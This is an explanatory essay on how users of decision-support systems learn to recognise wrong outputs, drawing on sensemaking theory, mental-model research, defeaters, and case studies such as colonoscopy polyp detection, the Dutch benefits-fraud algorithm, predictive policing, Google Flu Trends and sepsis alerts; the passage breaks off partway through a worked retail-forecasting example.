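# How users of decision-support systems learn to spot wrong outputs

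## Decision-support systems, sensemaking and mental models

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, forecast, alert or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Doctors, judges, weather forecasters, child-welfare screeners and demand planners all use such systems, and all of the systems are sometimes wrong. Users who know roughly what a system does with its inputs can anticipate some of its errors, which is much harder for users who see only the output.

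*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical doctor whose hospital has bought diagnostic software. She enters a patient's symptoms, demographics and family history, and the software returns a diagnosis she had not considered and does not believe. A bar chart ranks the inputs that most influenced the diagnosis. But it leaves out that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, that the model had little training data on similar patients, and that the nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family. The doctor has to treat the patient without knowing whether she or the software is wrong.

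A system's output is what it shows its user. The doctor's system gives a category. Other systems give a number, such as a 70% chance of rain, a yes or no, or an alert when a measurement crosses a threshold. Silence can also be an output, because a nurse whose monitor raises no alarm will usually assume that nothing is wrong.

### Sensemaking

Sensemaking is fitting observations into an account of what is going on, and changing the account when they do not fit. The idea comes mainly from the study of organisations and the study of experts at work.

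In *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (2005), the organisational theorist Karl Weick, with Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, describes sensemaking as people turning their circumstances into a situation they can put into words and act on. Weick's *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (2020) presents this as a loop in which people form hunches from a flux of experience, put them into words and act on the words, and their actions change the flux. People do much of this in retrospect, and they settle for an account that is plausible but not necessarily accurate. Kaur and colleagues apply this to machine learning and propose that people who have a plausible explanation of a model's output will not look for the correct one. They present this as a prediction from Weick's theory. If it holds, explanations may not help users spot wrong outputs.

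Weick also describes a bias toward similarity. People want as few disruptions as possible, so they interpret new events as similar to past ones. His example is the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, anomalies had become an accepted and routine part of the shuttle's performance before the disaster. To counter this bias, Weick recommends holding belief and doubt together, as wildland firefighters do. They use lookouts and radio contact based on what they believe about the fire, and they keep escape routes and safety zones in case they are wrong. A user can likewise act on an output while keeping some way to find out if it is wrong.

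The other source is Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions in the field. Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, observe that people always come to events with some viewpoint, however minimal. The paper calls this viewpoint a frame, and it may be a story, a script or a map. The frame determines which observations count as data and what the person expects. The data can then support the frame or conflict with it. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, divide sensemaking into six activities: elaborating a frame, questioning it, preserving it, comparing it with others, seeking a new one, and reframing. One or two early observations usually serve as anchors that determine the initial frame, which is one reason a bad start is hard to undo.

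One turn of the cycle might begin with a forecaster who relies on a system that combines readings from six weather sensors. The sensors come from a hypothetical example in Nelson (2018), *Bridging the Gap Between Micro- and Macrocognition*, which places three at one Michigan university and three at another, 100 miles away.

1. The forecaster has a frame: snow is falling at the northern site and the equipment works. She therefore expects the three sensors there to agree. She has no such expectation across the two sites, where sun at one and snow at the other would be unremarkable.
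2. Two of the northern sensors report snow and the third reports sunshine. This violates the expectation.
3. She can explain the reading away (a gap in the clouds, perhaps) and keep the frame. Sieck and colleagues call this preserving the frame, and they call the arguments people use for it knowledge shields.
4. Or she can question the frame and look for more data. If the odd sensor also reported sunshine all through the night, she has reason to distrust the forecast whatever the weather is doing (an undercutting defeater, in philosophers' terms). A colleague at the site who looks out of the window and sees snow contradicts the sunny reading directly (a rebutting defeater).
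5. She reframes: one input is broken, and forecasts that lean on it will come out too sunny. Now she has a new expectation, and she knows which other forecasts to check.

Preserving the frame is sometimes right. A gap in the clouds can explain an odd reading, and a forecaster who rethought her whole understanding of the weather each time she saw one would never issue a forecast. But explaining away a real fault feels much the same to her as explaining away noise.

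Sieck and colleagues tested how experience affects the way people respond to a surprise. They gave laypeople, trained novices and officers with field experience a real case from Kosovo, in which the US Army was escorting a bus that took Serb students to college. The army cut the escort from two armoured vehicles to one and then to a single guard on board, and ridership fell from 60–80 students a day to 10. Most participants (73%) identified the drop as the central problem, regardless of experience. Far fewer asked why the students had stopped riding: 10% of laypeople, 4% of novices, 23% of the field-experienced group and half of those classed as experts. When it came to asking whether somebody other than the students was making the decision, the shares were 5%, 9%, 23% and half. The students' mothers were keeping them off the bus, and only three participants guessed anything of the kind.

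The experienced officers did not know the answer any better, but they were more ready to ask what had caused the anomaly. The case is a single scenario and involves no decision-support system, but it shows that people can notice something is off without asking what would produce it, which matters for anyone who reads outputs for a living. Sieck and colleagues also found that experts and novices went about sensemaking in broadly the same way, and that the experts differed mostly in having a richer stock of mental models.

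### Mental models

A mental model here means the beliefs about what a system does that a user relies on to predict its behaviour. These beliefs are rarely complete. Sieck and colleagues think a comprehensive model of a complex, open system is unrealistic even for experts, who instead assemble a usable one as needed from fragments: local links between cause and effect, rules of thumb, and familiar patterns of cues.

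Users' beliefs about a system can be structural or functional. Structural knowledge is knowledge of how the system produces its output, including its inputs, the weights it gives them and its training data. Functional knowledge is knowledge of how the system behaves in different situations, but not why. A doctor who has read that her diagnostic software was trained only on adult patients has structural knowledge. A colleague who has noticed that it does badly with teenagers has functional knowledge, and the two may well distrust the same outputs. But because the first doctor knows the reason, she can guess that the software will also do badly with infants before she has seen it used on them.

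Most accounts of mental models stop at how a thing works. Joseph Borders, Gary Klein and Ron Besuijen began with that definition and gave it up after a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators, the people who run a plant from its control room. In the revised version, which ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* summarises, a mental model has four parts:

- how the system works
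- how the system fails
- workarounds, meaning ways to get the job done when it does fail
- confusions, the points at which people misread the system

Eight operators in one industry are weak evidence for a general definition, but the additions suit decision support well. A screener could know every input to a risk score without knowing which families it is wrong about. Knowing how the system fails means knowing something about its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A workaround is what the user does about a case the system gets wrong. Confusions belong in the list because some apparent errors are the user's own, such as reading a score that only ranks cases as a probability.

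### Does it help to know how a device works?

Many people operate machines they do not understand. Kieras and Bovair give the telephone as an example in their 1983 technical report, *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*: almost everybody can place a call, but very few could describe the switching network. They wanted to know when it helps to understand how a device works internally. The report's experiments were published in a journal the following year.

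In one experiment, forty people learned to make an indicator light flash on a small control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. They learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned by rote. The other half first studied a description and a diagram in which the panel controlled the "phaser bank" of the starship *Enterprise*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into either of two accumulators and on to the phasers. This group had to pass a quiz on the material. Both groups then received the same training in the procedures.

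| | Taught how it works | Rote |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all retention tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures, one week later | 78% | 71% |
| Short-cuts taken where one existed, one week later | 48% | 16% |

Participants in the model group spent about 1,140 seconds learning the model and saved only about 760 seconds of training. They also still made errors. When the main accumulator's light was on and the phasers did not fire, the fault had to be in the phasers, so switching to the other accumulator was pointless. Anyone who understood the diagram could have worked this out, but 80% of those who had studied it tried the other accumulator anyway, compared with 90% of the rote learners. The model group was also far more likely to give up without pressing the firing button, because they had wrongly concluded that the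 device could not work.

In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. On their first run through the malfunctions, the five who knew the model tried about 9 actions per situation, and the five who did not tried about 23. Those without the model complained that the device was random or that the experimenter was tricking them, and some came up with false rules, such as that the device would not work twice in a row. Those who knew the model saw the same behaviour as lawful. By their last run, though, the two groups needed almost the same number of actions. The group without the model had caught up by trial and error, on a panel where every attempt brought an immediate and unambiguous result.

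The starship story mixed several kinds of information, so a third experiment separated them. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) reports it in full. Thirty students worked in four conditions, with or without the *Star Trek* setting, and with or without specifics about which control was on which path of the power flow. Students given the specifics needed an average of 6.3 actions to work out a procedure, compared with 21.0 for those without them. The setting made no significant difference, and an explanation of the invented physics of phasers did not make up for not knowing how the parts were connected.

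The knowledge that helped was therefore a narrow kind of structural knowledge, the kind from which a person could infer what to do next. Kieras and Bovair conclude that such knowledge can help even when it is superficial and incomplete, and that it is mainly useful when practised routines no longer apply, as in a malfunction or a novel task. By analogy, a user of a risk score probably gains little from learning what family of algorithm produced it and more from learning which facts about a case it doesn't use. The analogy is limited because a control panel is either working or broken, whereas a statistical system can give a wrong output with every part working. The participants were also operating a device, not judging whether to believe one.

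*Effects of mental model quality on collaborative system performance* found that, among people navigating with the help of automation, those with vague mental models were less likely to identify the automation's errors and performed no better overall than people with no model at all. Nelson ran four experiments with a simulated weather forecasting system and found that participants who estimated probabilities well also tended to make better evacuation decisions and to be better at detecting and correcting the system's errors. Nelson attributes this to a single mental model that serves all of these tasks, but general differences in ability or attention between participants could produce some of the same pattern.

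### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is a well-known failure that can occur when users' trust in a system does not match its reliability. Users follow the system, or miss a problem it did not flag, despite available evidence that it is wrong. Following a wrong output is an error of commission, as when a doctor treats the diagnosis on the screen although a laboratory result in her hand rules it out. Missing a problem the system did not flag is an error of omission, as when a monitor gives no alarm and the doctor overlooks a fall in blood pressure that is plain on the chart.

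Algorithm aversion is avoiding a system's advice after seeing it err, even when that advice is better than one's own judgement. Users make no mistake if they drop a system that is worse than they are, or set aside a single output because they have good reason to expect an error.

In Klein's terms, a user with automation bias keeps the frame "the system is right" despite contrary data, while an algorithm-averse user abandons it after one surprise. A user who has some idea of how the system fails can instead reject a single output and keep using the system.

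Surprise does not reliably push people toward that middle course. *Sensemaking and AI* (Domenico di Prisco and Silvia Dello Russo, 2026) reports three experiments on how people respond to unexpected AI suggestions whose reasoning they cannot see. When participants' own frames had just failed, they became more likely both to accept the AI's suggestion blindly and to work hard at explaining it. Thinking aloud, they shifted from the original task to working out why the AI might be right, and ignored other cues. They doubted their own understanding rather than the AI's. The third experiment added evidence that this can harm performance when the suggestion is wrong.

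## What a bare yes or no leaves out

During a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Several companies sell software that helps with the search. According to *Toward a Human-Centered* (2025), these products plug into existing endoscopes, run the live video through a neural network and draw the result directly onto the picture, so the doctor sees either a mark around a patch of tissue or no mark.

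*Measurements, Algorithms, and Presentations of Reality* (2023) uses colonoscopy as a case study for its MAP model, which divides what a medical AI system does with an observation into three stages, each of which loses some information. Measurement turns the observation into data that a computer can store, the algorithm transforms the data, and presentation returns a result to the user.

The camera records only the part of the wall it faces, so it misses tissue behind a fold or under mucus. The system also lacks the patient's family history and the reason for the examination, which the doctor has read in the notes.

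The algorithm scores how much each patch of the picture resembles a polyp. Very different scenes can produce the same high score. Van Berkel, Opie and colleagues (2022) report in *Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-Supported Continuous Interactions* that bubbles, mucus, wrinkles in the wall and diverticula (small pouches) all set off such software by mistake. The score alone does not show which of these was in the picture, or whether the network had trained on many similar patches.

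At the presentation stage, the system shows the score only as a circle. Showing so little makes sense because endoscopists have to keep their attention on the live image, which, as Van Berkel and colleagues point out, leaves little room for anything else. But the circle around the mucus looks the same as one around a polyp, and a patch that barely qualified for a circle looks the same as one that scored near the maximum.

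### The threshold

What turns the score into a yes or no is a threshold. Scores above it produce a circle and scores below it produce nothing.

Many patients are sent for a colonoscopy because a test result exceeded another threshold. The faecal immunochemical test measures haemoglobin, a blood protein, in a stool sample, and a screening programme chooses the cut-off above which a result counts as positive. Stoop explains that bowel-cancer screening programmes can move the cut-off to balance sensitivity (the share of true cases the test catches) against specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), or to suit the number of colonoscopies available. Whether a result is positive can therefore depend on the capacity of local hospitals as well as the amount of blood in the sample.

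If the cut-off were 20 units, readings of 21 and 400 would both be positive, and readings of 19 and 0 would both be negative. Someone who sees only the yes or no can't tell that the patient with 19 is much closer to the patient with 21 than to the patient with 0.

### Epistemic dependence

*Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes users as epistemically dependent on a system when they have difficulty verifying its outputs independently. Dependence comes in degrees. To check an output, the endoscopist can wash the mucus away and look. Recruiters who use HireVue, software that scores recorded job interviews, could in principle watch the recordings, but they rarely have time.

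From 2013 the Dutch tax agency used an algorithm that gave benefit applications a risk score and labelled some of them as potentially fraudulent. An official decided whether to investigate, but management had chosen to give officials as little information as possible, so they saw only whether an application had been flagged as suspicious. They could open the full file only after deciding to investigate. By then, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report, officials often viewed the applicant very critically, and small mistakes on a form could lead to penalties. The algorithm wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and the affair helped bring down the cabinet in 2021.

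Experience with a system only partly reduces users' dependence on it. Users who get feedback can learn how reliable the system is overall, but that does little to help them tell whether a particular output is wrong. The feedback is also often one-sided. For example, a recruiter never finds out how the good candidates the software rejected would have done.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp connect this to a debate in philosophy about when a belief is good enough to act on. One popular view is that people should act only on what they know. Nobody can know something false, so a user who acts on a wrong output breaks this rule and has no way of noticing. The usual objection is that someone who goes to the fridge for milk, unaware that a thief has taken it, has done nothing unreasonable. A weaker rule, requiring only a justified belief, would permit what both the milk drinker and the recruiter did. The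 recruiter's decision would still be bad, and under either rule Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose the same remedy, which is to give users the information that counts against the output.

### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

Information that counts against a system's output is called a defeater. An undercutting defeater gives the user a reason to distrust the output, as the snow forecaster's odd sensor does. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is false.

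Either kind of defeater could have prevented the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane that the US warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's system at first correctly identified the plane as civilian. An operator then forgot to reset the system's range before the second reading, so it picked up a different aircraft, parked at an Iranian base, and returned "military". The crew had two rebutting defeaters available. One was the commercial flight log, but the ship's sharp turns scattered the papers, and the region's four time zones confused the operator checking the schedule. The other was the plane's altitude, which was rising when an attacker's would have been falling, but it was displayed on a screen far from the one that tracked the flight path. A warning about the range setting would have been an undercutting defeater, because it would have removed a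 main reason to think the approaching plane was military without showing what the plane was.

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported with its highest level of certainty that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received the report, had about 25 minutes before a missile might strike. After five minutes, he decided that it was probably a false alarm and reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a first strike would involve more than five missiles and partly because he distrusted the system. Sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had triggered the warning.

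Petrov's distrust was an undercutting defeater, and his belief about first strikes was a rebutting one. Ground radar had detected nothing, but it would have detected nothing so early in a real attack either, so its silence was no evidence one way or the other. He could use what he knew about first strikes only because the output included the number of missiles. If it had been a bare "attack", he would have been left with his distrust. (One success does not establish how often the same reasoning would dismiss a real attack.)

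### One alarm, two meanings

To define defeaters exactly, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp borrow from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen. Let H be the claim that the output makes, E the fact that the system produced that output, and K whatever else the user knows. The degree to which E supports H is the log likelihood ratio:

support = log [ p(E given H and K) / p(E given not-H and K) ]

The fraction divides the chance of getting this output if the claim is true by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is anything that reduces the support when added to K. A rebutting defeater must make H less probable both for someone who has seen the output and for someone who has not.

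Suppose an alarm flags 80% of true cases and 5% of all other cases, and 10% of cases are true. Then one of the alarm's inputs fails, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 40%. For 1,000 cases, the figures are:

| | All inputs working | One input failed |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Other cases flagged (of 900) | 45 | 360 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 18% |
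| Likelihood ratio | 16 | 2 |
| Support (log to base 2) | 4 | 1 |

Users who know about the failure should treat a flag as probably wrong, but the screen shows the same yes in both columns, so users who don't know will keep treating it as probably right.

Learning of the failure is an undercutting defeater. It weakens the flag as evidence, which moves the probability back toward the base rate of 10%. If the alarm got so bad that it flagged true and false cases at the same rate, the likelihood ratio would be 1, the support would be 0, and a flag would leave the user's probability at 10%.

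A rebutting defeater can bring her estimate lower than that. Suppose all the inputs are working, and she also has a separate test that comes back negative for 90% of false cases and 10% of true ones. A negative result lowers the chance that a flag is right from 64% to about 16%. If she knew nothing else about the case, a negative result would lower the chance that it is true from 10% to about 1%.

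The two defeaters leave her almost equally doubtful of this flag (18% and 16%), but the negative test applies only to this case, while the failed input gives her reason to doubt every flag until someone repairs the input.

Replacing the yes with a numerical score would separate the narrow calls from the clear ones, but a score calculated from a broken input is also wrong, and it may indicate just as much confidence. The user can discount it only by knowing something about the input. The example also holds the base rate fixed, when in practice it can change with the season or after an unusual event.

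### Five sources of wrong outputs

Engineers routinely list the ways a machine could fail and decide in advance what to do about each. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest doing the same for the information a system gives its users, and list five sources of error.

| Source | Example | Information that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| General inaccuracy | Software that is right 90% of the time labels a video of a dog "cat" | It relied mostly on the grass (undercutting); there is barking on the soundtrack (rebutting) |
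| Dataset shift | A model estimates job seekers' prospects from data older than a new training scheme | The case is unlike the training data (undercutting); the job seeker qualifies for the scheme (rebutting) |
| Missing inputs | A score counts school degrees but no other skills | The applicant has learned to code (rebutting) |
| Bias | A hiring algorithm rejects a woman | It recommended a man with the same qualifications (rebutting) |
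| Spurious correlation | A system predicts criminality from photographs of faces | There is no scientific evidence of a link (undercutting) |

The list is uneven, as the paper partly acknowledges. Bias is mainly a moral objection, and a biased output can still be correct. The paper includes it because nationality or gender seldom causes what the system predicts, so an output that depends on either is suspect. Spurious correlations are the hardest to catch because exposing them usually takes outside research.

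Users have the best chance of predicting a system's errors when those errors come from dataset shift or missing inputs. Both produce systematic errors, which recur in the same direction under the same conditions, and the user may well know about those conditions even when the model has no data on them. Errors from general inaccuracy are much harder to predict, because a user can know that one output in ten is wrong without having any idea which.

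Knowing about a systematic error is not enough to spot wrong outputs if the system gives only a yes or no. The Dutch agency introduced its checks in response to fraud by Bulgarian criminals, who registered people at false addresses. Once the fraud came to light, the criminals moved to other regions and methods. Many people who worked with the system knew this, according to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, but the agency did not update the model. Even an official who knew could not tell whether a particular "suspicious" flag was based on the old pattern or on something else. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose listing the features that weighed most in each flag and noting any that reflect a method fraudsters have abandoned. They would also show officials outside evidence in the applicant's favour, such as several years of registration and tax payments at the stated address.

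A user can understand a system completely and still be unable to tell whether a given output is right. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine an extreme case, an algorithm that flips a coin to choose between yes and no. A user who understands this algorithm knows to ignore its output, but she needs another source for the answer. Displays that explain an output have the same limit. They can show that a system relied on poor evidence, but no explanation of the *Vincennes*'s identification system would have included the airline's timetable.

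### The case for simple outputs

A mark on a screen is quick to take in and can help even without an explanation. Van Berkel and colleagues describe a double-blind trial by Wang and colleagues with 1,010 patients. Doctors performed some colonoscopies with real detection software and the others with a sham version trained to mark harmless structures that look like polyps. The real software significantly raised the detection rate for adenomas, the most common pre-cancerous polyps.

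It helps that the doctor can check each mark against the tissue. In an experiment by Van Berkel and colleagues, 21 endoscopists used a videogame controller to steer through 14 short video clips. The researchers had marked the clips themselves, drawing circles around real polyps in six and around bubbles, mucus, wrinkles or diverticula in the other eight. For the clips with bubbles or mucus, participants said 88% of the time that they would wash the area in a real procedure, which is a direct way to look for evidence that the mark is wrong (a rebutting defeater).

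Checking has drawbacks. Participants slowed down within about half a second of a circle appearing, whether it was right or wrong, and they still misjudged 14% of the clips that contained a polyp. One nurse endoscopist worried about the time it would take to be satisfied that "it is the machine and not myself making the incorrect call". Most participants, though, did not find the false circles much of a hindrance, and some thought a second look was worthwhile anyway. At least one manufacturer likewise presents its device's results only as a reference for diagnosis, according to *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2024), a document from NICE, England's health-technology assessor.

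Simple outputs also make an organisation more consistent, because two people with the same flag get the same treatment whoever is on duty. The errors are consistent too, as dual nationals in the Netherlands found. Simple outputs also save people work. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, a police research unit sends weekly burglary forecasts, without explanations, to regional analysts, who evaluate them and pass them on toward the patrols. In *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing* (2025), Beer, Mindlin and colleagues call this "uncertainty absorption", a term from sociology. One unit takes responsibility for a judgement based on incomplete information and forwards only the judgement, which makes decisions easier for everyone further along.

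Uncertainty remains even when a system gives only a yes or no. Beer and colleagues had no access to the police model, so they trained a stand-in to reproduce its risk labels. In some regions, about 63% of the areas the stand-in marked as risky had the same label from the police model, while in others about 22% did. A patrol that received only the stand-in's label could not have known which rate applied.

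Another argument for simple outputs is that extra information can lead people to override a system when they should not. In the alarm example, if every input is working, a user who dismisses a fifth of the flags on irrelevant grounds would avoid 9 false alarms but miss 16 true cases. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that defeaters take time to consider and that some users may make worse decisions with them. An undercutting defeater can also leave a user without an answer. They conclude that a system should display a defeater only if it is strong enough, with the threshold depending on the stakes. For the tax agency, they would list the important features only for applications that the algorithm had flagged.

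In a thesis based on experiments with lay users, Zhang found that people were especially prone to over-rely on AI recommendations when decisions were difficult and after repeated use. Both conditions are common in professional work. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) tested a system for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system helped clinicians form hypotheses and choose laboratory tests instead of concentrating on a final prediction. The clinicians found it less intimidating and more like a teammate, but this doesn't show whether they made fewer mistakes.

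On balance, a simple output suits a user who has another way to examine the case and enough time to do it. An endoscopist usually has both, but the Dutch officials had no other information when they had to decide.

### Crime predictions without reasons

Patrol officers in Philadelphia had plenty of information of their own but could not compare it with what the software had used. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) describes an experiment that ran from June 2015 to January 2016. For every shift, a program called HunchLab predicted where property crime or, in the second phase, violent crime would occur, and marked three 500-foot squares in each police district. Some districts assigned a car to the squares, and researchers rode along and wrote 101 sets of field notes.

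Officers judged the squares by what happened in and around them. Two officers said the software had not moved their square after a recent homicide a block outside it. One of them complained that after a shooting, it "does not put you there the next day". They had also received roughly the same squares three nights in a row, with no violent crime in them. Other officers rejected the whole idea. One said, "No computer algorithm can interpret real life," and another told the researchers to ask street officers where the squares should go.

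Some of these doubts were better founded than others. Shootings do lead to retaliation nearby, so the officers had relevant knowledge about where to expect the next one. But HunchLab's model already accounted for the fact that crimes tend to recur near recent ones, along with seasonal patterns and many other factors. The officers saw only a square, so they could not tell whether the software had left out the homicide or had included it and still ranked other places higher.

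The three quiet nights were weak evidence of an error. Violent crime is so rare in such a small area during a single shift that even a well-chosen square will almost always stay quiet, and Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case in which officers came across a predicted crime in progress. The officers seem to have read a square as a prediction that a crime would happen there, when it meant only that one was more likely there than elsewhere. In the mental model matrix, this is a confusion, and a probability next to each square might have cleared it up. The experiment's design also included a small random element to stop the same squares from coming up every day, so anyone trying to work out from the outputs how the system chose squares was partly studying noise.

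Not all the reactions were hostile. One officer with years of experience in her district was surprised to find herself on streets she had never patrolled, and others valued the time to talk to residents. Officers also accepted the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that the maps were more welcome because officers could interpret them for themselves, or because nobody had to work differently.

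The study had no group of officers who received reasons with their squares, so it cannot show that reasons would have made the predictions more useful or more welcome. Much of the officers' anger was instead about having to stay near a quiet square while emergency calls went to their colleagues.

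## How seasons and events produce predictable errors

The crime-prediction software in Philadelphia accounted for seasons and recent crimes, but the officers had no way of knowing this. Many systems omit such factors, and a user who knows what a system leaves out can often predict when it will be wrong and in which direction.

Errors of this kind usually come from dataset shift, a difference between the data that developers used to build a model and the data it now receives. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* gives a formal definition. If x is the inputs and y is what the model predicts, a dataset shift is a difference in the joint probability distribution of x and y between the training data and the new data. Seasonal variation is one cause, and changes in clinical protocols and in people's behaviour are others. The joint distribution has two parts:

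p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x given y)

A decision-support system relies on the base rate, which is how common the predicted thing is, and on what the inputs look like when that thing is present and when it is absent. The base rate changes when flu becomes rare in summer. The inputs change when a news report prompts healthy people to search for flu symptoms, even though no more people have caught flu.

To expect a particular error, a user needs to know what goes into the system, what the model does with it, and what has changed. Four routes to such errors are common:

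- The model has no input for the season or for special days.
- An input stands in for the thing of interest but also reacts to something else.
- The past data contain a one-off event, which the model repeats.
- The threshold for an alarm stays fixed while the base rate changes.

### A missing calendar variable

Suppose a town has 10 burglaries a week from April to September and 20 a week from October to March. A model fitted to whole years of records, without the date as an input, will forecast about 15 every week, which is 5 too many all summer and 5 too few all winter.

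A model that uses only recent records makes its errors at different times. From 2015 until December 2025, the Dutch police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which divided each area into squares 125 metres across. According to the Algorithm Register's official description, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the system counted incidents of a given crime in or around each square over 12 weeks, as well as known suspects living nearby. It used these counts to estimate the chance of another incident soon.

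A simpler forecast averages the last 12 weeks. If burglaries double from 10 to 20 a week in October, the forecast is only 13.3 four weeks later and takes the full 12 weeks to reach 20. When burglaries fall again in April, the forecast is too high for just as long. Users who know how many weeks the forecast averages therefore know roughly when the error will end.

These are errors in the level of the forecast, and they may not matter to someone who sees only a map of the riskiest squares. If burglaries double everywhere in October, the same squares stay at the top. The map goes wrong when crime moves from one place to another with the season, such as to a seaside district that fills with visitors in July. The district will rank too low when the visitors arrive and too high after they leave.

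Users need to know which inputs a system has. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) describes two early American tools. One used calls to the police and the type, time and place of past crimes, while the other also used the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. Before a big match, an officer whose map takes no account of sport could reasonably expect more trouble near the stadium than it shows. Making the same adjustment to a map that already includes the fixture list would risk counting the match twice.

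Even a system that records the time can mislead. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* is a 31-month study of the intelligence officers who had to explain CAS's predictions to Dutch police managers. The officers wanted to know why the system so often predicted burglaries in the morning. They found in the police records that burglary victims who had been out all day could give only a range of times, such as 08:00 to 18:00. They reasoned that the system must be using the start of the range, so its predicted times would tend to be too early. The officers suggested a different calculation, but the data scientists kept their own.

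### A stand-in that reacts to something else

Many systems cannot directly measure what they predict, so they use something easier to count. Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness, a figure that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published about two weeks late.

Google's engineers searched 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some terms unrelated to flu were bound to match. Searches about high-school basketball matched well, presumably because people play it in winter, and the engineers removed such terms by hand. The terms they kept also seem to have partly tracked winter. When swine flu spread outside the normal flu season in 2009, their system missed it completely.

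The engineers updated the model that year, and it later erred in the other direction. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC's figure in early 2013.

Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the high flu estimates than alarming news coverage, which was a common explanation. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could produce more flu searches from the same number of sick people. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the system's errors, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. News coverage may have contributed by leading healthy people to search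 for flu, but it cannot account for two years of high estimates, and the model had handled earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu.

Outsiders could not trace the errors to particular searches, because Google never published the 45 search terms it used. But anyone who compared the estimates with the CDC's later figures could see that one overestimate usually followed another, and that the errors varied with the time of year. This functional knowledge was enough to improve the estimates. Google Flu Trends alone had a mean absolute error of 0.486. A simple projection from old CDC data and the time of year had an error of 0.311, and a combination of the two, which also used the system's own recent errors, had an error of 0.232. The searches therefore contained useful information. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Twitter*, likewise stress that the system's problems are not inherent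 to research with this kind of data.

Clinical systems also use stand-ins for what they are meant to measure. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a short guide for doctors, note that after a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may come in for a check. A model that treats a visit as a sign of illness will overestimate their risk. Conversely, when people stop doing what a system counts, its estimates will be too low. CAS relied on reports from the public, so a neighbourhood whose residents had given up reporting burglaries would have looked safer than it was.

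Fever is a sign of sepsis, but in spring 2020 many patients had a fever because of COVID-19. That April, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm widely used in American hospitals, because nurses said they were getting too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks earlier. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's.

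| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the share of patients who set off the alarm came from cancelled routine operations, not fever. The cancellations left the hospitals with fewer patients, who were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have set off the alarm, the share would have gone from 9% to 14% with no extra alerts. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day.

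Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious, but these counts can't show that, because Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Some may have been, since many of the patients were gravely ill. More than a quarter of those in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. But even a correct alert could mislead, because many hospitals' procedures for responding to one assume a bacterial infection. A nurse who knew that the model treated fever as a sign of sepsis could have foreseen the extra alerts, but not how many of them would be wrong.

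### Past data that repeat a one-off event

A shop forecasts each week's sales by averaging last week's sales and sales in the same week last year. Sales are normally 100 a week. Last year a festival raised sales to 300 in week 20, but this year the festival is in week 22. The shop orders extra stock whenever the forecast is above 150.

| Week | Last week | Same week last year | Forecast | Actual sales | Order extra? |
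|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 | Yes (wrong) |
| 21 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | No (right) |
| 22 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | No (wrong) |
| 23 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 100 | Yes (wrong) |

A manager who sees only the yes or no finds that the system is wrong in three weeks out of four, and may well stop using it. One who knows the recipe and the date of the festival can predict all three errors before week 20 begins:

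1. The forecast for week 20 includes last year's festival, which will not happen that week, so it will be too high.
2. Neither of the numbers behind the forecast for week 22 includes a festival, so it will be too low.
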